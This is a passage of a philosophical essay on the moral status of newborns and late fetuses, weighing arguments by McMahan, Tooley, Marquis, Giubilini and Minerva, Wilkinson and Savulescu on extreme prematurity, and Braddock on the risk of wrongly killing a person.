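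McMahan tries a version of his example about dogs with untapped potential on his students. He tells them that a few chimpanzees, trained intensively from birth to age ten, have developed minds like a four-year-old's. Students who believe the story tend to say that a chimpanzee whose potential nobody develops is just a chimpanzee. McMahan then admits that he made the experiments up. The students' answer counts against the idea that unused potential gives high moral status. It is weaker evidence about a baby, who needs only ordinary care to become a person and will do so unless someone intervenes.

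### Infanticide

Tooley accepted that, on his argument, killing newborns can be permissible. He thought everyday observation makes it perfectly clear that a newborn has no concept of itself as a continuing subject. Until psychologists could say when the concept appears, he proposed allowing infanticide for a short period after birth, such as a week. He chose a week because the grounds for wanting an infant dead would usually be evident by then, but his principle could allow infanticide much later. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 49% thought that self-consciousness first develops at around six months or later, and only 13% thought that it is present by birth.

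Bentham thought infanticide a lesser crime because nobody old enough to understand it would be afraid. He wrote that it would not give "the slightest inquietude to the most timid imagination". He may be right about fear, but this is an odd reason to rely on, because it treats the newborn's inability to understand the danger as grounds for taking its killing less seriously.

In 2012 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva revived the argument in "After-birth abortion: why should the baby live?", published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They argued that a newborn, like a fetus, is only a potential person, and that preventing a potential person from becoming an actual one harms nobody. They concluded that killing a newborn should be permissible wherever abortion would be, even if the baby is healthy. They thought adoption was not always a better option, because it might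 distress the mother more.

The article drew worldwide anger, and its authors received anonymous death threats. They replied that they had written for other philosophers and had not proposed changing the law. McMahan, whose essay appeared in the same journal the following year, condemned the threats and urged critics to answer the argument.

He gives one answer in his own essay, where he argues that it is too all-or-nothing to claim that a being without self-consciousness cannot be harmed by dying. If an infant would have had a good life, its death deprives it of experiences that would have been good for it and that nobody else could have had. On his account of time-relative interests, this harms the infant, though less than death would harm an older child. He adds that people other than the parents can care for a baby, so reasons for killing it are seldom strong enough to outweigh this harm.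 This is also a good reply to the point about adoption, since a mother's distress is a weak reason for ending a life that someone else would gladly look after.

Marquis charged that theories based on personhood can protect infants only by adding *ad hoc* principles, whose sole purpose is to avoid an unwelcome result. The charge is fair against anyone who says that only persons have a claim to life and then extends the claim to newborns because society cares about them. That extension also wouldn't protect a baby whom nobody wanted. The charge doesn't apply to Tooley, who adds no such principle and accepts infanticide. It doesn't quite apply to McMahan either, since he uses the same measure of interests for newborns, fetuses and animals. His difficulty is that this measure gives newborns much less protection than most people think they should have.

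### Why every consistent view is uncomfortable

McMahan replies that people who find this intolerable probably hold conflicting beliefs. He argues that a baby born at 26 weeks and a fetus of 26 weeks may differ only in where they are. Anyone who thinks killing the baby is as bad as killing an adult must therefore say the same about the fetus. This would rule out much that people now accept, such as some late abortions after a doctor finds an abnormality.

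Some opponents of abortion will gladly accept this. In response, McMahan points out that nearly everyone thinks it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if a child needs one of its organs to survive. The argument from species overlap implies that a newborn's higher status than a chimpanzee's cannot come from its mental abilities. Its potential is also a doubtful basis, for the reasons his students gave, and some infants lack that potential.

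McMahan also argues that our moral status doesn't depend on belonging to the human species. He imagines a range of individuals produced by replacing chimpanzee genes with human ones, a few at a time. At one end is an animal that is almost entirely chimpanzee but has the human genes for building a brain, and so thinks as we do. Near the other end is an individual who is almost entirely human but has a chimpanzee's brain. If being human were what mattered, the second would have our status and the first would not. McMahan finds it arbitrary to reply that being human and having a human mind are each enough, because a mind like ours gives its owner an obvious stake in living, and meeting the biological test for a species does not.

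McMahan also thinks our convictions about infants are less firm than they seem. He once advised a hospital committee about a fetus with Down's syndrome and a heart defect that would be fatal within a year of birth without surgery. The parents wanted to decline the operation, and the rest of the committee agreed. McMahan pointed out that nobody would have accepted this for a child of one or two. In 1995 the American Medical Association briefly endorsed taking organs from living infants with anencephaly, but withdrew its endorsement because of religious opposition.

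These examples are weaker than the argument about chimpanzees. The committee may have been wrong, and the case concerned letting a child die rather than killing one. People who approved of taking organs from infants with anencephaly presumably believed that the infants would never feel anything. McMahan believes this too, but if Sal-Sarria and colleagues are right about the brainstem, some infants without a cerebrum may be able to suffer.

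He concedes that there is one good explanation of why killing a newborn is worse than killing a chimpanzee: the newborn loses a longer and better life. Marquis gives the same explanation, but they disagree about whether to discount the loss for the newborn's weak ties to its future. Without the discount, killing a newborn is at least as bad as killing an adult, but the same reasoning applies to a late fetus, and to an early one if it is the same individual as the later newborn. With the discount, killing a newborn is a lesser wrong. People who want to protect newborns fully and to allow late abortion for a wide range of reasons have to base the difference on something other than the victim, such as the woman's claim over her body.

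### A baby born at 25 weeks

The same disagreement comes up in hospitals. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2024), in *Should Parents be able to Request Non-Resuscitation*, debate the case of a woman in Singapore who is likely to give birth at 25 weeks. With intensive care, her baby would have about an 80% chance of surviving. Survivors have about a 50% chance of no or mild impairment and a 20% chance of major impairment. The parents fear disability and ask the doctors to let the baby die.

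Savulescu argues that doctors should respect the parents' wishes, because people disagree about where a life stops being worth living and the parents would bear much of the burden. He also argues that since some jurisdictions allow abortion after 24 weeks for conditions such as Down's syndrome, it should be equally permissible not to resuscitate a newborn of the same gestational age for a similar reason.

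Wilkinson answers that parents may not refuse a treatment that would clearly benefit their child, which is why courts override Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions for their children. A British framework sets its threshold at a 50% chance of survival without profound impairment. Wilkinson reads this as the point above which doctors can be confident that most of the infants they treat will benefit. On the figures given, this baby has about a 64% chance of surviving without major impairment and a 16% chance of surviving with it.

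Savulescu's appeal to consistency might instead lead someone to restrict late abortion. Wilkinson's argument depends on giving full weight to the baby's distant future. If we discounted that future because the baby has only weak psychological ties to its later self, months of painful treatment now could outweigh decades of good life later, as in McMahan's *Suffering Now*. Few parents or doctors reason this way about a baby who will probably do well, which is some evidence against using the discount to decide about treatment.

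The two agree that doctors who are convinced that treatment is best for the baby should offer the parents the option of adoption. They also agree that parents should have more discretion where they would have to pay ruinous medical bills themselves.

### The risk of killing a person

Perhaps we don't need to know which account is right. Braddock argues that an act is wrong if it carries a substantial chance of wrongly killing a person. In his example, a demolition expert sees something moving inside a building where street children sometimes play. It is probably a stray animal, but if she checks she will miss her deadline and lose her job. Plainly she should not set off the explosives without checking.

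His moral argument, which he uses to support a ban on most abortions after 10 weeks, is roughly this:

1. There is a substantial chance, more than one in five, that a fetus older than 10 weeks is a person with a serious right to life.
2. If it is, abortion is the unjust killing of a person, except where the woman's life is in danger.
3. It is wrong to run a substantial risk of unjustly killing a person without an overriding reason.
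4. The usual reasons for abortion are not strong enough.
5. So abortion after 10 weeks is wrong, except where the woman's life is in danger.

The second and fourth premises depend on the woman's claims. Braddock offers several kinds of evidence for the first premise. Experts and the public are divided, somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40, so he thinks confident people on either side should become less confident. Fetuses older than 10 weeks resemble premature newborns, whom the law protects. Women who miscarry after 10 weeks, including many who support abortion rights, typically grieve as they would for a child.

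This evidence is suggestive, but each part is open to question. Some of the grief comes from the hopes attached to a wanted pregnancy. A resemblance in body and movement does not show a resemblance in mind, and Sal-Sarria and colleagues find no sign of mental activity at 10 weeks. People who disagree about abortion may also be disagreeing about the woman's rights, or may think that a fetus has some moral status but less than a person has.

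The comparison with the demolition expert is also weak because she knows that children matter and is unsure whether one is in the building. With abortion, we may know the relevant biology and be unsure which moral theory is true, as the Epicurean was unsure whether death is a harm. If both kinds of uncertainty count equally, the reasoning applies to much more than abortion. Braddock says the reasoning doesn't rule out killing animals for food, because the chance that this is homicide is not substantial. But he also accepts that the graver the harm, the smaller the chance needed to condemn an act, which is why drunk driving is a crime. The expert should wait even if there is only a 1% chance that a child is inside. Likewise, someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that Ebert is right about animals has a strong reason not to eat bacon when she could eat beans instead. Braddock could accept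 this, or he could say that small chances that unusual moral theories are true don't count. He would then have to explain why small chances of hitting a child do.

The chance that a fetus has a full claim to life also depends on how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 10% chance to the view that every human organism has full worth, 10% to the view that losing a valuable future is enough and that a fetus can lose one, and 30% to the view that all conscious subjects have full worth. If there is a 5% chance that a fetus of 11 weeks is conscious, the total chance is 10 + 10 + 1.5, or 21.5%. If she gives the first two views only 5% each, the total is 11.5%, well below Braddock's threshold. At 30 weeks, with an 80% chance of consciousness, the totals are 44% and 34%. The argument from risk is therefore much stronger late in pregnancy, while at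 10 weeks it depends mostly on how likely one thinks the views of Marquis and of Lee and George are to be true.
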